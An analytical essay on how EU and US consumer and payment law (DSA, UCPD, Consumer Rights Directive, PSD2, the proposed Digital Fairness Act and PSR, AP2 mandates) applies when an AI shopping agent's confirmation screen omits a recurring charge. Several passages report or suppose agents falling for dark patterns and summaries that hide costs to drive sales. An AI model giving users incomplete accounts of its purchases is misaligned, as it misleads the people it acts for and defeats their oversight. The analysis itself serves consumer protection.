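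One group saw a neutral choice between accepting and declining. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, with "Accept and continue (recommended)" already selected and "Other options" as the only alternative. Anyone who chose the alternative then had to pick a statement, such as one saying they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version that added several screens of information, each with a forced wait, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

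Strahilevitz (2022) later gave California's privacy regulator two sets of acceptance rates, because some people abandoned the survey before finishing.

| Screen | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. The gap in the bottom row implies that about one person in eight quit the aggressive version, and leaving them out makes that version look more persuasive than it was.

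Even so, about 250 of every 1,000 people accepted with the mild design, whereas 110 would have accepted with a neutral screen. More than half of those 250 therefore accepted because of the design. Nobody could tell from the records which ones, since all 250 pressed the same button.

The price of the plan made little difference once a dark pattern was in use. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while urging people to act immediately did not. The Lisbon prompt hides information, so it resembles one of the strongest techniques even without a countdown or guilt-inducing button.

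### The general EU rules

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. This ban covers very few AI agents' confirmation screens. A private shopping agent may not be an "online platform", since the term covers services that store users' content and spread it to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks. Article 25 also excludes any practice covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) or the GDPR, and a screen that sells a consumer something will nearly always fall under the UCPD.

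Rida relies on the DSA to argue that the business that designs the steps leading a user to agree should be the first held responsible if those steps are deceptive. The conclusion is sensible, but the UCPD is the safer legal basis for a purchase.

The 2005 UCPD bans businesses from using misleading or aggressive practices toward consumers. Under Article 7, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out or obscures material information that the average consumer needs, and doing so is likely to change that consumer's decision. A regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The Lisbon prompt looks hard to defend under this test, because a recurring charge that breaks the user's budget is plainly material. The provider could argue that Article 7 takes account of limited space, but "then €29 a month" would fit on a phone screen.

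Bundling products is not unlawful in itself. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that offering personal loans together with unrelated insurance was not unfair in all circumstances, so authorities had to examine how the lender presented the offer. The court also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decision, even though the law presumes that such a consumer is reasonably observant. Evidence about habituation or pre-ticked boxes could therefore help a regulator. The Lisbon user has little need for such evidence, because even a very careful reader would have missed a charge that wasn't on the screen.

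### Is "Confirm" a lawful order button?

Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive is more precise. When a consumer orders online by pressing a button, the button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If it isn't, the contract does not bind the consumer. Directly before the order, the trader must also show clearly what the consumer is buying, the total price, how long the contract lasts, and how to end it. For a subscription, the price includes the cost per billing period.

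In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a customer had reserved four double rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com by pressing a button marked "Buchung abschließen" ("complete booking"). He never arrived, and the hotel charged a cancellation fee of €2,240. The Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether it makes the obligation to pay clear, so other information shown during the booking can't make up for an unclear label. It left the German court to decide whether Germans necessarily and systematically associate "booking" with an obligation to pay.

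"Confirm" is vaguer than "complete booking", since people also confirm appointments and email addresses. The European Commission's guidance lists "confirm" among the labels less likely to comply, while "confirm purchase" is acceptable. Under *Fuhrmann-2*, displaying "Lisbon trip, €1,168" above the button would not make the label compliant.

The free first month doesn't exempt the lounge company from the rule either. In *Conny* (2024), a tenant had hired a company online to recover excess rent and owed a fee only if it succeeded. The Court held that the button still had to make the obligation to pay clear. The lounge fee is also conditional, because the user owes it only if they don't cancel in time.

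Which button the rule applies to is less clear when an agent is shopping. The user taps "Confirm" on the agent's screen, and then the agent may press a lawful "Buy now" button on the hotel's website. If the agent's click counts as the user's order, the hotel has complied, but the user never saw the label. If the user's tap counts, the hotel could lose its contract because of a label chosen by a company it has never dealt with.

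*Fuhrmann-2* somewhat supports the second reading, because Booking.com's wording put the hotel's contract at risk. But Booking.com was selling rooms for the hotel, while a shopping agent acts for the buyer. The safest course for an agent's provider is to write a compliant label anyway. "Buy flight and hotel: €960 today, €0 later" would probably comply under either reading.

### Extras that nobody ticked

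Article 22 of the same Directive requires express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main product. If a trader infers that consent from a default option that the consumer has to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, the consumer can get the extra payment back.

How this applies to the lounge membership depends on what happened during checkout. If the airline sold the membership as an add-on with the box already ticked, and the agent left it ticked, the airline inferred consent from a default, which Article 22 forbids. But if the box was empty and the agent ticked it, the airline received an active acceptance and has a much better defence. The user sees the same €0 in either case, so only a log of the checkout would show which one occurred. Article 22 also applies less clearly to a separate contract with an independent lounge company than to an airline's own add-on.

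EU air-services law is stricter for flights, requiring sellers to offer optional extras on an opt-in basis. In *ebookers.com* (2012), a travel portal had automatically added cancellation insurance to customers' flights unless they removed it. The Court of Justice applied the opt-in rule even though an independent insurer supplied the cover. The agent added the €48 policy in much the same way. Whether its provider counts as selling the flight is open to argument, but a court would probably not accept that a provider had no part in the sale if it assembled the total and added the insurance.

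### American law

The United States has no federal rule about the wording of order buttons. Its main federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

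The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon under ROSCA over enrolment in Prime, its subscription service. The FTC's evidence of what employees knew included their description of the business of driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". Shortly before trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion (a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which it can no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

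The user did not give informed consent to the €29 charges, because the Lisbon prompt never mentioned them. The lounge company could reply that its own page disclosed everything and that the customer's agent accepted. It might cite an August 2026 decision in which a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent (Legal 500, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. But that case concerned computer-fraud law, and treating an agent's visit as its user's doesn't make the user informed about everything on the page.

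The FTC tried to go further in 2024 with a "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking. ROSCA still requires a simple way to cancel, but it doesn't define "simple" in any detail.

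Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. Under the state's regulations, a company's intent is relevant but not decisive. The rule covers personal data, so it could invalidate the user's permission to share travel plans with the lounge company but not the membership itself. To challenge the membership, the user would turn to California's separate law on automatic renewals, which requires express affirmative consent to the renewal terms. "Confirm" could be an adequate label under that law if the terms were clearly displayed beside it, but the Lisbon screen didn't display them.

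### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU has taken a position. Its rules would apply 12 months after it came into force.

Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording is close to the DSA's, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, without the DSA's carve-out. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements.

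The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make ten specific dark patterns unlawful in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, lists examples, including presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. A Lisbon prompt whose only visible button was "Confirm" might well be covered by the ban. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the list because, although existing law often prohibited such tricks already, regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, and the tricks kept spreading.

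Article 26 of the proposal would have people choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a price limit), or none. They could change this choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show essential information, including the price and the trader's identity. The Lisbon prompt names no sellers, so it would fail this requirement even if its total were complete. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, which presumably excludes the travel insurance, so one tap could confirm four purchases covered by the new rule and one that isn't.

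If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation whatever setting the user had chosen. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. Providers would have a reason to avoid commissions, because an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking each time. But a provider that kept commissions would send users many more prompts, and the evidence on habituation suggests that people would soon stop reading the disclosures.

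Christopher Busch, a law professor quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), explains that a free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed this when the trial ended. The Lisbon user would get a reminder after the first month of lounge membership and wouldn't be charged if they didn't reply. But the rule covers only free trials, and Busch warns that a company could charge a symbolic €1 to avoid it. For an agent comparing prices, €1 is almost the same as free, so its summary could easily omit the difference.

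Domínguez de Olazábal objects that other parts of the proposal leave too much work to users. For addictive features such as endless scrolling, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch, and she expects a repeat of cookie banners. Her article leaves agents for separate analysis, but the choice of confirmation level has a similar weakness. Someone eager to try a new agent could switch off confirmation on the first day and forget. A company that steered people towards that option might break Article 29. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this article bans interface designs that undermine compliance with the new digital rules.

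### Do agents fall for the same tricks?

Early evidence suggests that AI agents are susceptible to dark patterns, such as guilt-inducing buttons and pre-ticked boxes. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang gave web agents 700 tasks on pages containing dark patterns. The patterns steered agents to the bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models given more time to reason were more susceptible, and warning the agents in their instructions didn't reliably help.

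Ersoy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found a lower rate, with agents falling for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. The two studies used different websites and tricks, so neither figure is a general failure rate, and both tested models that companies have since replaced. But the finding about larger models is a reason not to assume that newer agents no longer have this problem.

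A study by Tang and colleagues suggests why capable agents might fail when they meet dark patterns. Their agents often didn't recognise the patterns, and sometimes recognised one but carried on because they prioritised finishing the task. An agent booking a flight may leave a pre-ticked lounge membership selected because the booking goes through either way. People failed for other reasons, such as habit and mental shortcuts.

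According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of that study, people overseeing agents avoided more of the manipulative interfaces, but their attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. They were watching the agent work, so they had far more information than a shopper who sees only the final prompt.

A rough calculation shows how much the prompt matters. Suppose an agent lets an unwanted extra into the basket 70% of the time. If the prompt shows only the total, the user can't catch the extra, so it is bought 70% of the time. If the prompt describes the extra plainly and users approve it as often as Yan's participants approved the unrequested lounge pass (32%), it is bought about 22% of the time, somewhat below the 31% for people facing dark patterns without an agent. These figures come from different experiments, and some of Yan's participants may have wanted the pass, but the gap between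 70% and 22% is too large to be explained by rounding.

Sellers could also design tricks that work only on software, such as text that people can't see. EU law currently measures a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, and Rida argues that this benchmark should remain human. A human benchmark protects users from being held to a higher standard because they had an assistant, but it also makes it awkward to challenge a page that would never have fooled a person. A regulator could argue that the page still distorts the consumer's purchase through the agent, though the law's drafters in 2005 were plainly not thinking of purchases made this way.

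### Who answers for the screen?

Before AI agents, the company that wrote an offer usually designed the page where the customer accepted it, or hired someone who did. In the Lisbon case, the lounge company writes the offer, the agent selects it, and the agent's provider designs the screen, so each company can blame the other.

| What went wrong | Who most clearly answers |
|---|---|
| The lounge page hid the €29 charge, and the agent missed it | The lounge company |
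| The lounge page stated the charge clearly, but the agent's screen left it out | The agent's provider |
| The lounge page hid the charge, and the provider earned a commission on the sale | Both |

The lounge company can't excuse a misleading page by arguing that a better agent would have recognised it as misleading. In the second row, it has a good defence against a charge of deception. It may still lose the sale, because under the agency rules described earlier the user is bound only by purchases within the agent's authority. The provider is a business dealing with a consumer, so the UCPD can apply to its screen even when it sells none of the products itself.

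The commission in the third row matters under existing law too. The UCPD bans showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher ranking. An agent choosing a hotel after being told to find a trip looks a lot like a search engine returning its top result for a query.

Rida would have courts ask whether the design served the user loyally and how the businesses behind it behaved. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, likewise trace manipulative design to business incentives and to companies' advantages in power and information. This approach is useful when no person wrote the misleading text. If a provider trains or adjusts its agent to complete as many purchases as possible, its choice of what to reward may lead the agent to leave awkward facts out of summaries more often, even if no employee asks for that.

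### Poor summaries and deceptive ones

A confirmation screen can be badly designed without being a dark pattern. Suppose the Lisbon prompt listed all five purchases with accurate terms but put "non-refundable" near the bottom, in the same type as everything else. Many people would miss it, and the consequences screen that Hossain and colleagues tested would probably work better. But EU and US law generally don't require a company to use the best available design.

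The original prompt is worse because it leaves out a material charge. In the EU, that could make it a misleading omission even if a software fault caused it. It would still be unfair to accuse the provider of deliberate deception based on one screen. A false statement, such as "no further charges", would be stronger evidence, and so would a pattern of errors that nearly always favoured a sale. Accidental errors should sometimes hide a discount or overstate a fee, so a pattern of only hiding costs is unlikely to be due to chance.

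An experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's could measure the effect directly. The provider could include the renewal charge in the prompt for only half of its users. If 5% kept the membership when they saw the charge and 40% when they didn't, the omission would account for most of the sales. That would prove the screen misled people, though not that anyone intended it to.

Online companies routinely run tests like this. A provider that saw such a result and kept the shorter prompt could no longer call the omission an oversight. In the United States, that knowledge can also expose a company to civil penalties. Outsiders can compare screens with sellers' terms, but the company keeps the test results and rejected versions in its own files, so a regulator would usually have to demand them.

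## What do EU payment rules make the tap prove?

Consumer law can hold the agent's provider responsible for a misleading screen. The user's bank has the narrower job of establishing that the account holder agreed to the payment, not that they wanted a refundable room. The main EU rules are in the 2015 second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and Regulation 2018/389, a set of technical standards drafted by the European Banking Authority (EBA). Neither mentions AI agents, but Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that both apply to agent payments because the EU has no special regime for such payments.

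### Consent to a payment

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the bank agree on the form of consent beforehand, usually in the account's terms and conditions. The payer can consent to one payment or a series, and can do so through the seller or a licensed service that starts payments for the payer.

The payer can also withdraw consent to a series of payments, which makes any later payment in the series unauthorised. A Lisbon user who did this could stop the €29 lounge charges but might still owe the lounge company money, because consent to the payments is separate from the membership contract.

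Article 64 requires much less than the GDPR does. It does not require consent to be informed or freely given, and the payer consents to the payment, not to the purchase. The Lisbon user can therefore validly consent to paying the hotel €540 without knowing that the room is non-refundable.

An agent makes even this thin consent harder to establish. If the user approves the payment in the bank's own app, the form of consent is clear. If the agent types in a saved card number and the bank asks for nothing more, the user's only approval may be a tap on a screen the bank has never seen. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it from an auditable record.

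### Two factors in one touch

Article 97 requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer opens an account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. The payer has to supply at least two of the following:

- something only they know, such as a password
- something only they have, such as a phone
- something they are, such as a fingerprint.

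The factors have to be independent, so that a thief who gets hold of one doesn't automatically get the other.

A single touch can meet the EU's two-factor standard for strong authentication, even if the user barely looked at the screen. When the user touches the fingerprint sensor, the phone can check the fingerprint and then use a secret key stored on the device, which also proves possession of the phone.

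SCA identifies the user only if the agent can't supply the factors itself. An agent that has the user's password and can read their text messages could enter the password and a one-time code with nobody present, but it would have much more trouble producing a fingerprint.

Long-lived access is another possible weakness. In a question submitted to the EBA in December 2025, a market participant complained that some banks issue tokens linked to a customer rather than to a particular payment. According to the submitter, a payment service could use such a token to start new payments without fresh authentication. The EBA rejected the question because an earlier answer already covered the subject, so this is only the submitter's account. If it is right, an agent's provider would have a clear reason to want such a token, because the agent could start payments without asking the user to authenticate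 each one.

### Linking the approval to the payment

Checking identity would be of little use if a criminal could wait for the real customer to authenticate and then change the payment. Dynamic linking prevents this by tying the authentication code to the amount and the payee. The "code" is usually a piece of data that the user never sees. For a €540 payment to the Lisbon hotel, Article 5 of the technical standards works like this:

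1. The payer learns the amount and the payee before approving, for example from a bank screen that reads "Pay Hotel Lisboa €540".
2. The authentication produces a code specific to €540 and to that hotel.
3. The bank accepts the code only if it matches the amount and the payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code, and the payer has to authenticate again.

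The bank must also protect what appears on the screen, so that malicious software can't display €540 while sending €5,400. Even a reduction in the amount invalidates the old code, such as when the hotel cuts its price by €5 after the user has approved.

The agent's prompt, "Lisbon trip, €1,168. Confirm", would fail at the first step, because "Lisbon trip" is not a payee. The purchase could still be lawful, because the bank may send its own request after the user taps "Confirm". In that case, the user approves twice, and PSD2 governs only what the bank's request must show. A provider that merged the two screens would have to name the payees.

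Dynamic linking protects the user from changes to the payment after they see it, but not from mistakes the agent made earlier. If the agent picked the wrong hotel, the code still securely ties the payment to that hotel.

### Five contracts and one code

How much a single code covers depends on how the money moves. If a travel site collects the whole sum and pays the sellers itself, the code covers €1,168 and the travel site. If the airline, hotel, car-hire firm and insurer each take their own payment, the user may have to authenticate four times. (The lounge company takes nothing on the day.)

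The technical standards also allow a payer to approve a batch of remote payments together. The code must then be specific to the total amount and the payees. An employer can use this rule to pay 50 people's wages without authenticating 50 times, and an agent could use it to pay for the Lisbon trip with one touch.

The batch rule is looser than the rule for single payments. It ties the code to the total and the list of payees, but its wording doesn't tie each payee to a particular amount. If the hotel's price rose by €30 and the car hire's fell by €30, the total and the list would stay the same. A careful bank might still stop the payments because the user agreed to different amounts, but Article 5 doesn't clearly require it to.

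Hotels and car-hire firms also like to reserve money on a card before they know the final bill. In that case, the bank may block funds only if the payer has agreed to the exact sum to be blocked, and the code must be specific to that sum. If the Lisbon car-hire firm wants to block €300 as a deposit, the user has to agree to €300, even though they may never pay it. If they return the car with €400 of damage, the code for €300 doesn't cover the other €100.

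A deposit that the user will probably get back therefore has to appear on a screen, but €319 in lounge fees might not have to. The table shows how other changes would affect a code for the Lisbon batch.

| Change after the user approves | Does the code become invalid? |
|---|---|
| The hotel's price rises from €540 to €575 | Yes, the total has changed |
| The hotel payment goes to another company | Yes, a payee has changed |
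| The hotel costs €30 more and the car €30 less | Apparently not |
| A refundable room becomes non-refundable at the same price | No |
| The trip moves to the following week at the same price | No |
| The lounge fee rises from €29 to €39 a month | No, the total covers only today's payments |

Blaming the bank for missing the last three would be unreasonable, because it doesn't sell hotel rooms and normally has no copy of the booking terms. But a provider that cites SCA as proof that its customers are in control is relying on a check that can't detect any of these changes.

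### Payments without authentication

Providers may skip SCA for some payments that the standards treat as lower risk. These are the main exemptions for shoppers:

| Type of payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Small online payment | Up to €30. Since the last SCA, either no more than €100 in total or no more than five such payments in a row |
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50. Since the last SCA, either no more than €150 in total or no more than five such payments in a row |
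| Low-risk online payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee each time, with SCA when the payer sets up the series |
| Payment to a trusted payee | The payee is on a list that the payer created using SCA |

To use the low-risk exemption, the provider has to analyse each transaction and keep its overall fraud rate below a ceiling, which is lower for larger payments.

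| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider that wants to exempt card payments of up to €500 must keep fraud to no more than 10 cents in every €1,000.

Because of these thresholds, the way a bundle is charged affects what the user sees. A single card payment of €1,168 is too large for the low-risk exemption. But if the sellers charge separately, the flight (€420), the car (€160) and the insurance (€48) are each under €500. A provider with a low enough fraud rate could let those three payments, worth €628, go through without SCA. Only the hotel, at €540, would be over the limit. The user might then see one bank request, for the hotel, and assume that it covered the whole trip.

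An agent could also make several small purchases before the user had to authenticate again. It could buy three €29 tickets separately if the bank counts the total spent, or five if it counts the number of payments. The exemption for trusted payees has no limit on the amount, so a user who added a travel site to their list could stop getting authentication requests for anything the agent bought there.

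Habituation is a good argument for exempting some payments from authentication, since customers who must give a fingerprint for every coffee learn not to check what they're approving. But an exempt payment still needs consent under Article 64. If the bank didn't authenticate the payer, the best evidence of that consent may be the agent's own prompt, which payment law doesn't regulate.

### The lounge company's later charges

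The lounge membership adds €0 to the Lisbon total, so neither the agent's prompt nor a code for €1,168 reflects it. The charges that begin in the second month fall under different rules, because they would normally be merchant-initiated transactions, which the merchant triggers under an earlier agreement without the payer taking part at the time. Most streaming and gym subscriptions work this way.

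PSD2 requires SCA when the *payer* initiates a payment, so a charge that only the merchant initiates doesn't need it. The payer must authenticate when setting up the underlying mandate online, because giving a company continuing access to a card carries a risk of fraud. After that, the lounge company could take €29 every month without involving the user.

The Lisbon approval can't serve as that authentication, because the lounge company wasn't one of the payees and €29 wasn't part of the total. To charge the card properly, the company would need a separate mandate that the user had authenticated. Authenticating it would at least give the user a second chance to notice the membership.

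It wouldn't necessarily show them the price, though. PSD2 requires dynamic linking for online payments, and a free trial has no payment to link on the day the user signs up. The bank's request might name the lounge company and show €0, or it might only ask the user to save a card. The user could easily mistake either request for part of checking out.

The lounge company might also skip the mandate and label its first €29 charge as merchant-initiated. The user's bank would see an ordinary subscription payment but not the agreement behind it. How easily a merchant can do this depends partly on the meaning of "merchant-initiated", which PSD2 doesn't define.

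### What the Payment Services Regulation would change

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) is close to replacing PSD2's rules on how payment companies treat customers, and it would supply the missing definition. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its version by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December (Observador, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro*, 2026).

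The full Parliament still has to vote, which is scheduled for 14 December according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's text unamended. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028. Until then, PSD2 and its technical standards remain in force.

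In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), Matt Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, considers what the new definition would mean for agents. MIT stands for merchant-initiated transaction. He argues that a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment, so the purchase can't be merchant-initiated and can't avoid SCA on that basis.

Berryman finds a further obstacle in Article 3(67) of the adopted text, under which a merchant-initiated transaction needs a mandate that the payer gives to the payee, based on an agreement between them. A shopper who uses an agent usually gives the mandate to the agent instead. Article 91 lifts the SCA requirement for payee-initiated payments only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

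This reading is convincing for the Lisbon trip. The user asked for the trip and then approved it, so they were plainly involved in the flight and hotel payments. The April compromise text of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also supports Berryman. It says the exception is for payments initiated "by the payee only" and criticises "abusive reliance" on merchant-initiated transactions to avoid SCA.

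Standing instructions are a harder case. Suppose a user tells an agent to reorder coffee whenever the price falls below €8, and the agent places an order while the user is asleep. The user was not involved that night in any ordinary sense. On Berryman's reading, the payment still isn't merchant-initiated, because the user never gave the coffee seller a mandate. The agent's provider would need another exemption, or the user would have to give the seller a standing mandate directly, and authenticate it if they set it up online with the payment provider involved. This is one practitioner's interpretation of a law that no court has yet applied, but the wording makes it hard to see how the agent's mandate could count as the seller's.

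Companies could still label such purchases as merchant-initiated. In 3-D Secure, the system that card issuers use to authenticate online payments, a company can mark a request made without the cardholder as "other payment". Berryman points out that this label records only what the company calls the payment and does not affect the legal test. He asks banks whether they already receive agents' purchases flagged as merchant-initiated.

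The new definition would not help the Lisbon user much with the lounge. If they had properly authenticated a mandate, the €29 charges would still go through each month without SCA. The April text sets somewhat better conditions for subscriptions paid by bank transfer. The payer and payee must have an agreement setting out the frequency and the amounts, including when the amounts can vary, and the payer must use SCA to set up the arrangement with their bank. These conditions would make the lounge's price easier to establish afterwards, but they don't require the agent's screen to show it.

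Dynamic linking would stay much as it is. Its purpose in the April text is to make the user aware "at all times" of the amount and the payee, with no mention of what they are buying. The text would also relax one part of SCA by allowing two factors of the "something they are" type, provided they are independent and the result is just as secure. That category includes "behavioural processes created by the body", so a bank might one day combine a fingerprint with the way the user handles the phone. The user could then approve a purchase with even less effort, but would learn nothing more about it.

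Spending limits could be more useful. The Portugal Brief explains that customers could limit their spending with each payment method, either per payment or over a set period. An increase made through an app or by phone would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. An agent that found a better but more expensive hotel couldn't rush its user into exceeding the limit immediately. But a bank's limit applies to a payment method rather than a trip. A monthly limit of €1,200 would allow the €1,168 charge and, in later months, every €29 charge, even though together they exceed the Lisbon budget.

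The regulation would also require banks to monitor transactions for fraud before carrying them out. The April text limits the data they can use to a list that includes the amount, the payee, the time, the customer's payment history and details of the device, but not what the customer bought. There are good privacy reasons for leaving that out, since few people want their bank to keep a record of every hotel room and pharmacy order. But a bank that follows the list couldn't notice when a customer who always books refundable rooms pays for a non-refundable one.

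### Fraud that passes every check

SCA reduces fraud, as its designers intended. The EBA and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that payments with SCA had lower fraud rates than payments without it, especially for cards. Card fraud rates were about ten times as high when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where SCA often isn't required. Some of that gap may exist because criminals prefer distant sellers for other reasons. But providers are supposed to exempt the payments that look safest, which should lower the fraud rate among payments without SCA.

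Osborne Clarke notes that, according to European reports, fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into making payments instead of attacking the authentication. Suppose someone posing as a relative in trouble persuades a user to send €540. The bank shows the correct amount and account, and the user approves with a fingerprint. Dynamic linking doesn't stop this fraud because it only ensures that the approved amount goes to the approved account, which here is the criminal's.

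In law, the user has authorised that payment. The Portugal Brief explains that the PSR would make banks refund customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank, but that a payment to a fake relative would generally still count as authorised. A person can therefore authorise a payment while being completely wrong about what it is for. The Lisbon user's mistake is milder and involves no criminal. They know they are paying a hotel €540 but are wrong about what they will get for it.

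SCA gives a bank good evidence of who approved a payment, how much they approved and who was to receive it. But if the agent can supply the factors, that evidence doesn't show that the user was present, and if a travel site collects the money, it identifies the site but not the hotel. Under Article 72 of PSD2, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it.

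SCA provides no evidence that the purchase matched the instruction, that the user knew about the refund terms or the later charges, or that they read the screen. Osborne Clarke recommends that companies record who gave consent, what the mandate included, which limits applied, whether SCA took place and exactly what the agent did. With those records, an investigator could compare "refundable if possible" with the room the agent booked. They would still need a record of the screen to find out whether the user was told the refund terms.

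## Can instructions given in advance replace approval at checkout?

The details that Osborne Clarke wants companies to record could be even more useful before a purchase. If software could read the user's limits, the seller and the payment company could check each purchase against them before any money moved, and the user might not need to approve anything at checkout. However, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

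Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a public design for limits of this kind. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its passkey standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

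### How AP2 records an instruction

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the seller. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be closed, meaning it applies to one finished basket, or open, meaning it sets limits for a basket that doesn't exist yet.

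When the user is present, the seller signs the finished basket, committing to the items and the price. The agent then drafts closed mandates for that basket and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app. The app shows the mandates to the user and asks for a fingerprint or similar proof of identity. Ordinary software has to run this screen, because a language model could misreport what the mandates contain.

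When the user plans to be away, the agent states its interpretation of the request, and the user approves open mandates in the same way. The agent later builds a basket and signs the closed mandates itself.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A finished basket and its price | Limits on a future basket |
| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody, as there are none | The user, or the agent's provider on their behalf |
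| Who signs the closed mandates | The user, or the agent's provider on their behalf | The agent |
| What the seller checks | The basket is the one the user approved | The basket is within the user's limits |
| What the payment companies check | The payment matches the one the user approved | The payment is within the user's limits |

An open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without that key. If a company's software doesn't recognise one of the mandate's limits, it has to treat the purchase as failing. The seller can then send the basket back to the user for direct approval.

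Afterwards, the seller signs a receipt for the basket and the payment processor signs one for the payment. An investigator can use the mandates and receipts together to establish what was in the basket, what it cost, which limits applied and whether anyone changed the data. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records.

### How other companies approach it

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, focuses on the means of payment. The seller receives a token that works only with that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A criminal could do little with a stolen token, but the seller and amount show little about what the user wanted.

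Visa has worked mainly on identification. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their messages to a shop's website so that the shop can tell them apart from other bots. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a common way to identify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two designs as complementary, with AP2 standardising how people give consent and Verifiable Intent standardising the evidence of it. The companies may end up with a shared standard, since members from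 Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group building on both designs.

A signed mandate doesn't change when the agent spends money, so it doesn't show how much of a budget is left. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit, but the fourth takes the total over it. The card is valid, and the fourth shop, which can't see what the agent spent elsewhere, has done nothing wrong.

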